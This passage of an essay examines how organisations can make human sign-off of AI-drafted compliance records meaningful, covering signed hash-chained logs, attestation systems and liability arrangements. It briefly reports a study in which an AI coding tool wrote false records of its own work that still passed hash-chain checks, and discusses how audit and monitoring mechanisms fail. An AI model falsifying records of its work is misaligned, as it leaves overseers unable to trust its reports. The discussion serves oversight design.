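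Critics of all these designs argue that they take time, which is true, and that people soon learn to click through them. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of Draft One, found that the software did not make officers write reports any faster. According to Techdirt's account of the research in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers spent significant time removing irrelevant information, correcting mistakes and adding important facts. Most of them still believed the software had saved time. Managers should therefore measure how long a check takes rather than rely on staff's estimates, which could be too high or too low.

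The argument about habit is harder to answer because none of the experiments above followed people for months. A step that makes an officer think in the first week may be automatic by the fiftieth report. A department can look for this by recording how often each step leads to a factual correction. If officers delete the planted sentence within seconds and almost never correct anything else, they are completing the step out of habit, and the department should change or remove it.

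### Separate accounts for drafter and signatory

If one account can draft, score and affirm, one person can do all three in a minute, or leave them to an AI agent that has the password. If each role has its own account, the drafter has no "Affirm" button. The signatory can accept a finding, dispute it or send it back, but can't change it. The system rejects an affirmation from any account that helped to prepare the record. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, proposes seven features for checking AI-written work, including a similar one called "role-based ratification workflows".

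The nearest evidence comes from AI agents checking each other. Sion and April planted 46 faults across three small programs. Tests written by the agent that had built the software caught 85% of them on average. A second agent, using the same model but without seeing the first one's tests or reasoning, caught 95%. When the second agent used a different company's model, it caught 85%. That model may have been weaker at the task, but the 95% result suggests that a fresh look at the requirements can help even when the checker and the drafter use the same model.

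Separate accounts don't guarantee an independent review. If Pellworth's president sees only what the IT manager and the product have prepared, she has no evidence of her own to check it against. People can also share passwords, and in a firm of 40 the IT manager probably administers every account, including hers.

### A new affirmation screen for Pellworth

Pellworth can't redesign SPRS, which belongs to the defence department. But its compliance product could add its own screens and withhold the finished entry until the president has completed them. The following design combines several of the ideas above, and nobody has tested the combination.

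The president logs in to her own account and sees no score. The screen has empty boxes for which systems staff can log in to from outside the building and who showed her. She can answer "I don't know yet" for now. She asks the IT manager and three people who work from home to show her what they use on an ordinary day, and one of them opens the old file server.

The product now shows its own list of systems beside hers. The file server appears only on hers, so the product changes every finding that should have covered it to "unknown". Suppose there are ten such findings, worth 26 points in total. The screen now shows a range of 78 to 104 instead of a score of 104, and it shows no status. The IT manager tests the server and finds that it meets nine of the ten requirements but lacks multi-factor authentication, so the true score is 99 or 101 and Pellworth cannot have conditional status until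 it fixes the problem. The firm blocks outside logins to the server, the IT manager records the evidence, and the score returns to 104.

Next, the IT manager locks the findings, and the product selects which of the passes the president will check:

- **Changed findings.** She checks every requirement worth three or five points that has gone from unmet to met since the last assessment. There are five, because the IT manager's earlier assessment by hand found five such gaps and the product now reports none.
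- **Physical controls.** She walks through the workshop to check visitor escorts, entry logs and the control of keys, which the software can't observe.
- **A random sample.** She checks 15 of the other 53 requirements worth three or five points. If any of them turns out to be a false pass, the product selects 15 more.

For each item, she looks at the evidence with the IT manager and types what she saw. At five minutes each, the 23 checks take just under two hours. A sample of 15 would have only a 28% chance of finding a single false pass among the 53, so the design starts with the question about systems and doesn't rely on sampling alone.

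Finally, the president writes in her own words why she believes the record is true. The screen shows the six remaining gaps and three buttons of equal size, which let her affirm the record, send it back with a dispute, or decline.

| Part of the record | What the software may propose | What the president enters unaided | What blocks submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Its own list, after she has entered hers | Systems that staff use from outside, and who showed her | A system that appears on only one list |
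| Findings | A status and evidence for each requirement | Any disputes | An unknown finding or an open dispute |
| Score and status | The arithmetic | Nothing | A status that the gaps don't allow |
| Sampled passes | Which ones to check | What she saw for each | A missing note, or a false pass that nobody has followed up |
| Conclusion | Nothing | Her reasons for believing the record | An empty field, or an attempt to affirm from the drafter's account |

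The president needs about three and a half hours, including an hour for the conversations and half an hour for the comparison and conclusion. Checking all 110 requirements would take her a little over nine hours. She does this once a year, so she is unlikely to get into the habit of clicking through, but she may forget how the process works.

She can still defeat the design by typing "looked fine" 23 times or by entering the score in SPRS herself. The staff she asks might also forget the file server, in which case the lists would match and the screen would let her affirm the original 104.

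The same sequence would be impractical for a doctor with 20 notes a day. A clinic could instead pick two patients at random and ask the doctor to write down their diagnoses and medicines before seeing the drafts. This would take only a few minutes, and the differences between the doctor's answers and the drafts would give the clinic a running estimate of how often the drafts were wrong.

Before selling Pellworth's new screen, a supplier could test it on practice records containing known false passes. Half of a group of officials would use the new screen and half the old one, and the supplier would count how many false passes each half affirmed. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the officials were still checking.

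## Records that tie an affirmation to one person and one version

Suppose Pellworth's president works through the new screens and affirms the score in March. In April, an update makes the compliance product rewrite part of the security plan. If an investigator asks in November what she affirmed, SPRS will have her name and the score but not the plan, and the firm's copy of the plan will have changed since she read it.

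Cryptographers worked out how to tie an affirmation to one person and one version of a text long before language models existed. A good record of an affirmation has five parts: a fingerprint of the exact text, a signature, a time, a statement of scope, and an entry in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

### How the five parts work

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes it to one that begins ef537f25. No publicly known method can find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

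Outside CMMC assessors have to submit fingerprints that work this way. DoD CIO's *CMMC Hashing Guide* (2025) provides a small program that makes them and then fingerprints the whole list. The assessor enters that last fingerprint in a government database. Pellworth assesses itself, so it can run the program but doesn't have to.

In the guide's example, the security plan, the company policies and a network diagram all have the fingerprint of an empty file, presumably because the demonstration used blank files. But a firm could seal an empty security plan in the same way, and the fingerprint would verify for six years.

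The signature ties the fingerprint to a person. The president has a private key, which only she can use, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Her device computes a signature from the fingerprint and the private key, and others check it with the public key. But if the compliance product holds the private key and signs whenever she clicks "Affirm", the signature proves only that somebody clicked while logged in to her account.

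Her computer's clock may be wrong, so an outside timestamping service should sign the fingerprint together with the time. The service doesn't need to see the plan. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and recording AI agents' actions, uses a standard format for such timestamps and aims to add "qualified" ones, which carry a presumption of integrity under EU law.

The president's signature could mean that she approved the wording, checked the facts or accepted the score, so she should also sign a statement of what her signature covers. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Pellworth's statement might read: "For the systems listed in version 6 of the plan, the firm meets every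 requirement except the six gaps listed. I checked the 23 items in my note of 3 March."

Finally, the affirmation goes into a chained log, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new entry)

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising AI agents' actions, includes a program that recomputes the fingerprints from the first entry onward and reports the first mismatch. Someone who controls the whole database could recompute every fingerprint to hide a change, so operators can also store the latest fingerprint outside the database.

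Such logs are practical for large organisations. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier research showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof, and similar logs protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) presents open-source software that links a model's technical history to people's approvals and waivers.

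### A paragraph regenerated after signing

Pellworth's log might contain these entries, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint of the plan | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | The product saves version 6 of the plan | 7c1e | 90ab | 2f60 |
| 42 | The president affirms version 6 | 7c1e | 2f60 | b815 |
| 43 | The IT manager archives the evidence | 7c1e | b815 | 4d3a |

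Version 6 states that nobody can log in to the old file server from outside the building. In April the product regenerates that paragraph from a template, and it now states that staff can log in from outside with a second proof of identity. In November the investigator computes the fingerprint of the plan on file and gets e09b. The president signed the fingerprint 7c1e, so the check fails, and the president can show that she never affirmed this text.

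The check would also fail if the new paragraph were the accurate one, and it doesn't reveal which paragraph changed. The firm can find that out only if it kept version 6, because nobody can reconstruct a plan from its fingerprint. A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. The hashing guide warns that file systems such as SharePoint may alter a file's hidden data when someone uploads it, which can change the fingerprint. It recommends storing the evidence in a zip file.

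Someone who wanted to hide the change would have to go further:

| What happens later | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| The product regenerates a paragraph | The plan no longer matches the fingerprint the president signed |
| Somebody puts the new fingerprint into entry 42 | The president's signature no longer matches |
| Somebody deletes entry 42 | Entry 43 refers to a missing entry |
| Somebody deletes entry 42 and recomputes the rest | The latest fingerprint differs from a copy held outside the firm |
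| Somebody leaves an event out of the log from the start | Nothing in the log |

The last row is the most serious weakness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made an AI coding tool write false records of its own work, and the tool's hash chain verified on all 28.

Finding an omission requires a second record that someone else writes. Zhao describes a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, and the mail system shows that it went out. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record that anyone approved that recipient and attachment, which the firm's policy requires. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. If the log is lost, Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", because a missing record doesn't show that the approval never happened. Zhao constructed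 this case for teaching and has not tested the method.

SPRS holds a second record of Pellworth's score but not of its plan. The firm could create a second record of the plan by emailing the plan's fingerprint to the larger supplier on the day the president affirms.

### Three proposals from 2026

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes "institutional attestation", modelled on how institutions control doctors and finance officers by requiring evidence before they act. An AI agent can plan freely but cannot carry out a high-risk action by itself. It declares the action to a central hub, which issues a random identifier and lists the facts that independent sources must confirm. Each source checks one fact and signs the result, the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse old evidence. The hub then refuses the action unless the evidence satisfies a fixed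 rule.

A rule for releasing new software, for example, might require one source to confirm that the tests passed, another that the change has at least two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a third that a scan found no serious weaknesses. Most of these sources would be computer systems. The rule involves people only by counting approvals, and on some coding platforms a program can give those too.

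Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can verify who signed a fact but not whether the fact is true. At Pellworth, nobody would vouch for the file server unless whoever wrote the rule had thought of it.

*xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an online identity service that also records human approvals. A person or an AI agent submits a proposed action, and the service notifies an approver, for instance through Slack or WhatsApp. If that person doesn't answer in time, it notifies others. The approver decides using a passkey, a private key on a phone or computer that its owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The service records the decision in a chained log with the action, the names of the proposer and approver, and the time. An agent has about 15 minutes to act on an approval.

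However, xChk seals the record with a secret belonging to the service, not with the approver's passkey, and anyone who has the secret can check a seal or forge one. A signature from the approver's own key would be better evidence in a dispute with the service or an employer. Passing requests to other approvers is sensible for urgent work, but Pellworth couldn't use it for CMMC, where only the affirming official may affirm.

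Humanly, a writing platform that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *HUMANLY*, certifies how someone wrote a text. It logs typing, pasting, help from its built-in AI, and when the writer leaves the window and returns. The certificate shows how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or got from the AI, and lets a reader replay the session. The platform signs the main fields with its own key.

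If the president used Humanly to type her reasons for believing the record, the certificate could show that she hadn't pasted them. She could still have retyped them from a chatbot on her phone, as Zhu and colleagues admit. The certificate is also less useful for the rest of her work, because a signatory mostly reads, and reading leaves few traces.

The three proposals have reached very different stages:

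| Proposal | What exists | What the developers tested | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional attestation | Proof-of-concept code | Nothing beyond two worked examples | Use in any organisation |
| xChk | A live service, with one documented outside website using its login | Response times | How long approvals take, or how carefully people approve |
| Humanly | A working platform with open-source code | Surveys of 90 people and 37 writing sessions | Text that writers bring in from elsewhere |

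In the 37 sessions, Humanly's detector had to distinguish people typing by hand from an AI agent operating the editor. It caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of the 17 human ones. With so few human sessions, the true rate of wrongly flagging people could still be as high as about 16%.

### Approvals of AI-written code

Software teams have kept approval records for years, and AI agents now write many of the changes that people approve. Farrag and Saber examined whether those records show that anyone did the checking the providers' terms require. Their archive of 121 items includes 18 policy documents from seven providers and covers GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to releasing the software. For each event, they noted who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences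 and what record remains.

Farrag and Saber compared the four tools at each of the nine events. The documentation did not describe a record that the user had done this checking for any of the 36 combinations. Of 18 checking mechanisms, 15 block the work until the check happens, but teams can leave off, switch off or bypass 13 of those.

An approval may not apply to the final version. GitHub has a setting that cancels an approval if somebody changes the code afterwards, and Farrag and Saber infer that it is off by default. A team can let GitHub merge a change (add it to the main code) automatically once it has the required approvals, and by then the approver may have moved on to other work. These teams face the same problem as Pellworth with its regenerated paragraph, except that no check fails.

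GitHub's audit log keeps review events for 180 days and does not record whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented. The page for each change does show approvals, so the gap is smaller in practice.

It is hard to prove that documentation lacks something. Other readers checked eight of the study's narrower claims that something was missing and refuted five, partly by finding pages the first reader had not cited. They did not refute the main finding, but it describes only what the companies had published by August 2026.

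Farrag and Saber also cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 AI-written changes by hand. They found that 5.5% of the accepted changes showed no visible interaction and 33.1% of the rejected ones had no observable reason for rejection. Some reviewers may have read those changes carefully without writing anything down.

### When a language model audits the reports

An organisation with thousands of signed records may want a language model to audit them. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain run by six AI agents. Each agent handled one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and filed a report. Half the cases contained a fault introduced at one of the first five steps. An agent that noticed a problem could state where it thought the problem had started. Another language model, the auditor, then read the reports and named the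 step responsible.

Arslan mainly planned to test whether shared responsibility would discourage agents from raising alarms, and whether this effect would grow in longer chains. The data did not support this hypothesis. The findings about the auditor come from secondary analyses, though Arslan repeated the most important one under plans fixed in advance.

The auditor mostly repeated what the agents had reported. In 7,996 cases where nothing was wrong and no agent had raised an alarm, it accused nobody. When nothing was wrong but an agent had raised an alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one set of agents and 62.6% with the other.

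Arslan then deleted one line from each report, the agent's suspected origin of the fault, and left the observations as they were:

| Agents that wrote the reports | Had any of them named the true origin? | Auditor correct with the line | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
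| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

On these figures, deleting the line improves the auditor's accuracy overall if the agents miss the true origin more than about a quarter of the time. In a second simulation, of software delivery, deleting it helped even more when the agents were wrong and did not clearly reduce accuracy when they were right. The line also misled two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though it misled Sonnet 5 less with one set of agents.

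When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had named the true origin, the auditor could still find it from the original documents in 60.3% of cases. So if Pellworth used a model to audit its findings, it should supply the raw settings and hide the "met" labels until the model had answered. Signing and chaining an incorrect "met" would only preserve the error, which the model could then repeat. The simulation used invented companies and provides no evidence about human auditors.

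### What the key-holder's act proves

A signed and chained record proves that somebody able to use a particular key approved a particular text, and a timestamp shows roughly when. The record doesn't prove that this person read or understood the text, or that the text is true. Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that even a complete set of records can't establish.

Even the link to a named person depends on whoever registered the key, and on the owner not lending out an unlocked phone.

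The records are still worth having because people dispute who did what. In *Lacey*, a signed log could have settled which law firm refiled the defective brief, although it wouldn't have made anyone check the citations.

### The cost to staff of detailed monitoring

An employer could try to get evidence of reading by also recording scrolling, keystrokes and the time spent on each page. In Humanly's surveys, people who inspected certificates rated the system 4.36 out of 5 on average for fairness and trust. Writers averaged 3.73 on a separate set of questions, which included anxiety about being recorded, and some were uneasy about how much detail the platform captured. The writers were paid volunteers doing a single task, and employees whose manager can read the log every day may well be more uneasy.

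Zhu and colleagues warn that recording could become routine surveillance and certificates a shortcut to discipline. They recommend telling writers what the platform logs, who can see the logs and how long they are kept. False alarms would also take time to investigate. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest sessions, a firm with 200 such sessions a month would have ten false alarms to look into.

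Detailed monitoring may also make the evidence worse. Staff who know that a manager counts the minutes they spend on a document have a reason to leave it open while they do something else. They may avoid writing down doubts in a permanent log, even though the signatory needs to see those doubts.

A firm can limit what it keeps without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* erases the content of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and decisions, so the log can still be verified. Pellworth could keep the signed plan, the scope statement and the president's note of her 23 checks for six years, and never record her keystrokes.

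## Arguments for and against resting responsibility on one named person

Pellworth's log can prove that its president affirmed version 6 of the security plan, but not whether she should answer for it if it is wrong. The IT manager gathered the evidence, the supplier wrote the faulty test, and the defence department paused the outside assessments that might have found the old file server. All of them had some control over the result, but the CMMC rule requires only the president's name.

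### Why name anyone

When no specific person has to check a record, people tend to assume that somebody else has checked it. Three lawyers at two firms handled the brief in *Lacey*, and each assumed that another had checked the citations. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible for it.

A person who knows in advance that she will have to answer for a record has a reason to ask awkward questions while the firm can still correct it. Suppose an hour of checking costs someone the equivalent of $100 and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If she alone would bear the disaster's $30,000 loss, the hour is worth $300 to her. If six colleagues would share the loss equally, the hour is worth only $50 to each of them, so nobody spends it. The incentive exists even though few people do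 this calculation.

Naming one person also helps outsiders. An investigator can ask that person how she knew the record was accurate, and she can't reply that the question belongs to another department.

Naming one person is not enough by itself, since the brief in *Lacey* carried a partner's signature. It can even do harm if others check less carefully as a result, as Pellworth's IT manager may if the president is supposed to catch the mistakes.

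### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried named responsibility on a large scale in finance. After the 2008 banking crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and for most other financial firms in 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run it.

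The regulators approve each senior manager before they take the job. The firm writes a statement of that person's responsibilities, and larger firms also map how the statements fit together, which should expose any area that nobody covers. If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator looks up whose area it was and asks whether that manager took the steps someone in that job could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they did, but dropped the idea before anyone used it.

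This test is stricter than the one in the False Claims Act. A president who clicks "Affirm" because she sincerely trusts the software may not have acted "knowingly", but she would struggle to show that she took reasonable steps. A president who had checked a sample of the requirements and questioned the IT manager could show this fairly easily, even if the score turned out to be wrong.

The case of the bank TSB is similar to Pellworth's. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready, and the PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised that supplier properly. The bank had already paid £48.65 million, so naming a person did not spare the organisation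 a penalty.

Evidence of the regime's general effects is limited, given its age. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, most of the firms surveyed said it had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to speak well of a regulator's rules when that regulator surveys them, and the banks all came under the regime at once, so there was no similar group without it for comparison.

When the authorities offered to cut the regime back, firms did not ask for it to be abolished. PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) reports "widespread appetite to streamline the regime, but without undermining its benefits". Their response is more telling because they bear the cost of the rules.

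The current reform of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime reduces administration but keeps the named managers. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), the first phase eases the rules on criminal record checks, references, statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, among other things, and most of it took effect on 24 April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) notes that firms' main comments to the PRA concerned the 12-week rule, which lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager before the regulators approve anyone. Sign-offs raise the same question of who may stand in, since an affirming official can fall ill in the week of the deadline.

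A second phase depends on new legislation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes to shorten the regulators' deadline for deciding on senior manager applications from three months to two. The FCA already meets the shorter deadline for 94.7% of applications and the PRA for 98% (FCA, 2026), so the change would affect very few people.

The regime was built for firms with compliance departments, while Pellworth has one IT manager. Pellworth could still easily adopt one feature of it, a single page stating that the IT manager answers for the list of machines, the head of production for visitor escorts and keys, and the president for having asked them both.

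### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room went off once the control system had signalled the valve to close. The operators believed it was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

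Pellworth's "met" label has the same flaw as that light, because it reflects one setting but readers take it to cover every remote login. Even so, the president is a poor example of a crumple zone. She chose the product, sets the IT manager's workload, and can ask anyone in the building in person. If she has no time to check, she is largely responsible for that.

Compare an official at a bigger contractor whose managing director makes her "compliance director" on Monday and expects an affirmation by Wednesday. She can't log in to the servers, the IT staff report to someone else, and the colleague who refused to sign last year no longer works there. She fits Elish's description closely. It is worth changing her circumstances one at a time:

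- **A month to prepare, but no access.** She can read the plan ten times, and it still won't mention a forgotten server.
- **Access, but no power to refuse.** She finds the server, and the managing director tells her to sign anyway. She is now worse off than before, because she knows that the record is false and the False Claims Act punishes knowledge.
- **Power to refuse, but no time or access.** She can withhold the affirmation until the firm gives her both.

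On this comparison, the power to refuse matters most, because the signatory can use it to obtain the rest. If an employer gives her more information but no right to refuse, it mostly increases her legal risk.

Even this official controls what she declares about her own checking. Jeffrey Stephan had about a minute for each affidavit at GMAC, so it would be harsh to blame him for a wrong figure in a loan file. But he also swore to personal knowledge he didn't have, and lack of time can't excuse that.

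### Conditions for a fair sign-off

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that software can break an old bargain in public service. Under this bargain, officials accept narrow limits on what they may decide, and in exchange they carry little blame for decisions made within those limits. Software can break it by taking away an official's discretion while the blame stays where it was.

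The software can't take the blame either. Punishment works on people because they can't switch off their dislike of losing money, rank or liberty. A developer can give a program something like an aversion, but the developer, an operator or an attacker can also remove it. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly attribute it to software.

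They conclude that whoever carries responsibility must have discretion and an aversion to punishment. A person in a moral crumple zone has only the aversion to punishment. They add that nobody can fairly take credit or blame for outputs that a human cannot verify to within some agreed range of certainty.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can verify a model's output without understanding how the model works inside, as long as they can compare the output with the input. Their example is a program that highlights the disputed points in two documents, where a reader can check the highlights against the text. This works less well for records about the world. Pellworth's plan, for example, could match every setting the product read and still leave out the old file server.

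Their argument is conceptual and concerns public bodies, but it carries over to companies without much strain. Discretion implies that the signatory can refuse. Verification requires access to the facts, time to look at them and enough knowledge to judge them. The aversion to punishment requires that she has something to lose. Three signatories compare as follows:

| Condition | Pellworth's president | Doctor with 20 drafted notes and 30 minutes a day | Sub-postmaster using Horizon |
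|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Yes, though the firm may lose contracts | Can rewrite a note but can't shorten the patient list | Could not trade normally without declaring the accounts |
| Access to the facts | Yes, if she asks her staff | Yes, having been in the room | Could count the cash but not inspect Horizon |
| Time | Yes, once a year | Enough for about six notes | Enough to count the cash |
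| Knowledge to judge | Partly, since she needs help with encryption | Yes | Not for faults in the software |
| Something to lose | Contracts, money and possibly more | Reputation and licence | Savings, livelihood and sometimes liberty |

The sub-postmaster's sign-off was very unfair, because the sub-postmaster had the most to lose and the least power to refuse. It seems fair to hold the doctor responsible for the six notes there was time to check, but less fair for the other 14, because the clinic decided that nobody would check them.

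These conditions could give every careless signatory an excuse. Asking about them before the signature would make that excuse harder to use, because a signatory who has confirmed in writing that she had the time, the access and the right to refuse can hardly deny it a year later. But the compliance director with the Wednesday deadline cannot refuse to sign that confirmation any more than she can refuse the affirmation itself, so somebody outside her chain of command, such as a non-executive director, would have to ask her the questions.

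### Liability on the organisation

If the clinic decided that nobody would check 14 of the notes, perhaps the clinic should answer for them. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for liability in clinical AI on 29 October 2026 that points this way. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's position that nobody should expect doctors to protect patients from harm by the software when so much of its development and use is outside doctors' control.

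The framework, as described in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026), divides responsibility among developers, doctors and the organisations that deploy the tools. Healthcare organisations should answer for how they select, introduce, govern and monitor AI systems. Doctors should answer for the clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise", but their oversight cannot make up for poor evidence or poor design. The framework is a professional body's policy and does not bind courts.

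Errors in AI-drafted notes show how such a division might work. A doctor who had been in the room and had time to read the note could have caught the unsupported aspirin allergy that Fox and colleagues found, so the doctor would answer for it. If the clinic had filled the doctor's checking time with extra appointments, the clinic would answer at least in part. If a product keeps recording physical examinations after telephone calls, the developer should have noticed before any doctor did. A court would probably focus mostly on the word "meaningfully", because a doctor with 90 seconds per note can exercise some judgement but not much.

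The AMA represents doctors, who gain when liability moves to somebody else, so its argument should be examined carefully. But the argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. The clinic sets the length of the patient list, and a doctor can't change that by being more careful.

A more serious objection is that an organisation can pay a penalty without anyone inside it behaving differently. MORSECORP and LOGZONE paid penalties, but no official did. A public hospital pays its penalties out of the budget for patients. The best answer is to combine organisational and individual liability, as British regulators did at TSB. The organisation pays for the harm, and a named manager answers for the schedule, purchase or monitoring that led to it.

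Organisations would also have to keep better records to defend themselves. Balonis, security chief of the software company Kiteworks, cites the company's survey of 459 security, compliance and technology staff. Half said they could not produce, within one business day, a full record of what data their AI tools had read. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in this finding and the answers are self-reported, but a hospital that couldn't produce such a record would have trouble showing it had monitored anything.

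Making the organisation liable may not make it easier for a doctor to refuse the software. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care by which courts judge doctors may come to include AI. A doctor who distrusts a product could then face a claim for not using it.

### Liability on the supplier

A supplier's mistake spreads to all its customers. If a compliance product with 2,000 customers has a faulty test, 2,000 presidents each have to discover the fault. At the three and a half hours that Pellworth's new screens require, they would spend 7,000 hours a year and many would still miss it, whereas the supplier could correct the test once. Legal scholars call the party in this position the cheapest cost avoider, and many of them think it should bear the loss. The AMA's older policy on AI similarly puts liability on whoever is best placed to know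 a system's risks and prevent the harm.

Contracts often do the opposite. An indemnification clause obliges one party to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might have to pay for a claim against its own supplier. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts.

Suppliers can fairly reply that they don't control what their customers connect or disclose. No supplier could have found Pellworth's file server if the IT manager had never listed it. Full liability could also raise prices beyond what small firms can afford. Suppose a product costs $3,500 a year and one customer in a hundred suffers a loss each year as large as LOGZONE's $507,144. The supplier would have to add about $5,070 to each customer's annual bill, more than doubling it. If one customer in a thousand suffered such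 a loss, the increase would be about $507.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems by making the supplier answer for what its product reports having tested. If the screen shows "met" for all remote logins but the test reached only the email system, the supplier would bear the loss. If the screen shows "met for the email system, other systems not tested", the customer would bear it. The rule would also reward suppliers for labelling results honestly, which contracts that put all the risk on the customer do not do.

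### Self-attestation against outside assessment

The Cyber AB, a non-profit that accredits the outside firms that assess contractors under CMMC, would rather have someone outside the contractor check the record before anyone relies on it. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), its reply to the defence department's request for comments, calls self-assessment and self-attestation a "failed methodology", even with the threat of the False Claims Act behind them. The Cyber AB sees only two alternatives, government inspection and certification by outside firms. It thinks the first is infeasible on the necessary scale, and its own role depends on the second.

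The body's account of its own experience is more persuasive than its slogan. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than both the practice assessment it later paid for and the government's official one. It also describes a conflict of interest for IT staff, who have to report gaps that their bosses may see as poor performance. If an organisation devoted to CMMC could not assess itself properly, a machine shop will probably find it harder. Pellworth has the same conflict of interest, because the person who knows most about the file server also left it running.

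Still, none of this shows how often self-assessed scores are wrong. MORSECORP and LOGZONE overstated theirs by a wide margin, but their cases became public because a whistleblower or an audit singled them out. The department could estimate the rate by having its own assessors re-score a random sample of firms. With 200 firms, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, and the assessors have examined more firms than that before. The department plans selected assessments during the pause, but if it selects firms that look suspicious, the results won't apply to the rest.

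The department cited cost and bureaucracy when it suspended the next phase of CMMC in July. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked firms in its request for comments whether their self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes". The question was sensible, but it would have been more useful before the suspension.

The Cyber AB answers the complaint about cost by noting that about 80% of the assessing firms are small businesses and have met the requirements themselves. But these firms specialise in security, and the figure leaves out candidates that the Cyber AB acknowledges tried and failed. It partly agrees with the department about bureaucracy. It reports having written risk assessments to match assessors' keywords, and considers much of the documentation out of proportion to its value. This admission deserves weight because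 it weakens the Cyber AB's own case. Language models are very good at supplying keywords, so text they draft may easily satisfy outside assessors who look for them.

The number of assessors also supports the department's case. The Cyber AB counts more than 110 assessing firms and 1,100 certified assessors, and about 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025, or roughly 105 a month. Certification lasts three years, so at that pace the system could keep only about 3,800 contractors certified. The department had expected 8,350 medium and large entities to need an outside assessment, which would take about 230 assessments a month, and small firms would add many more. The pace so far may reflect low demand more than limited capacity, since few contracts yet required certification. But the Cyber AB itself did not expect to have enough assessors until the end of 2028.

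Outside assessors have a conflict of interest too, because the contractor chooses and pays them. The Delve allegations describe how badly such an arrangement could fail in another market. The Cyber AB would reply that it accredits the assessment firms and enforces a code of conduct, which does set its market apart if it removes firms that pass every contractor.

The Cyber AB's list of options omits random inspection of self-assessed firms, which would cost much less than assessing every firm. Whether it deterred false scores would depend on the chance of being caught. A firm that saves $50,000 by leaving a gap open and would pay $507,144 if caught gains on average unless that chance is at least about one in ten. The department would have to inspect far more firms than it has so far, or raise the penalty.

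### Which disagreements evidence could settle

People who favour different arrangements often disagree about facts, and research could narrow those disagreements. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data.

| Question | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does naming one person lead to more errors found? | Fact | Planted errors in practice records, with and without a named signatory |
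| How often are self-assessed scores wrong? | Fact | Re-scoring a random sample of firms |
| Who can prevent a given error most cheaply? | Mostly fact | Comparing hours and costs for supplier, firm and signatory |
| How much protection of drawings justifies driving a small firm out of defence work? | Fairness, once the costs are known | Public argument and a decision by elected officials |
| Should a careful signatory pay for a false record? | Fairness | Agreement on what the signature is for |

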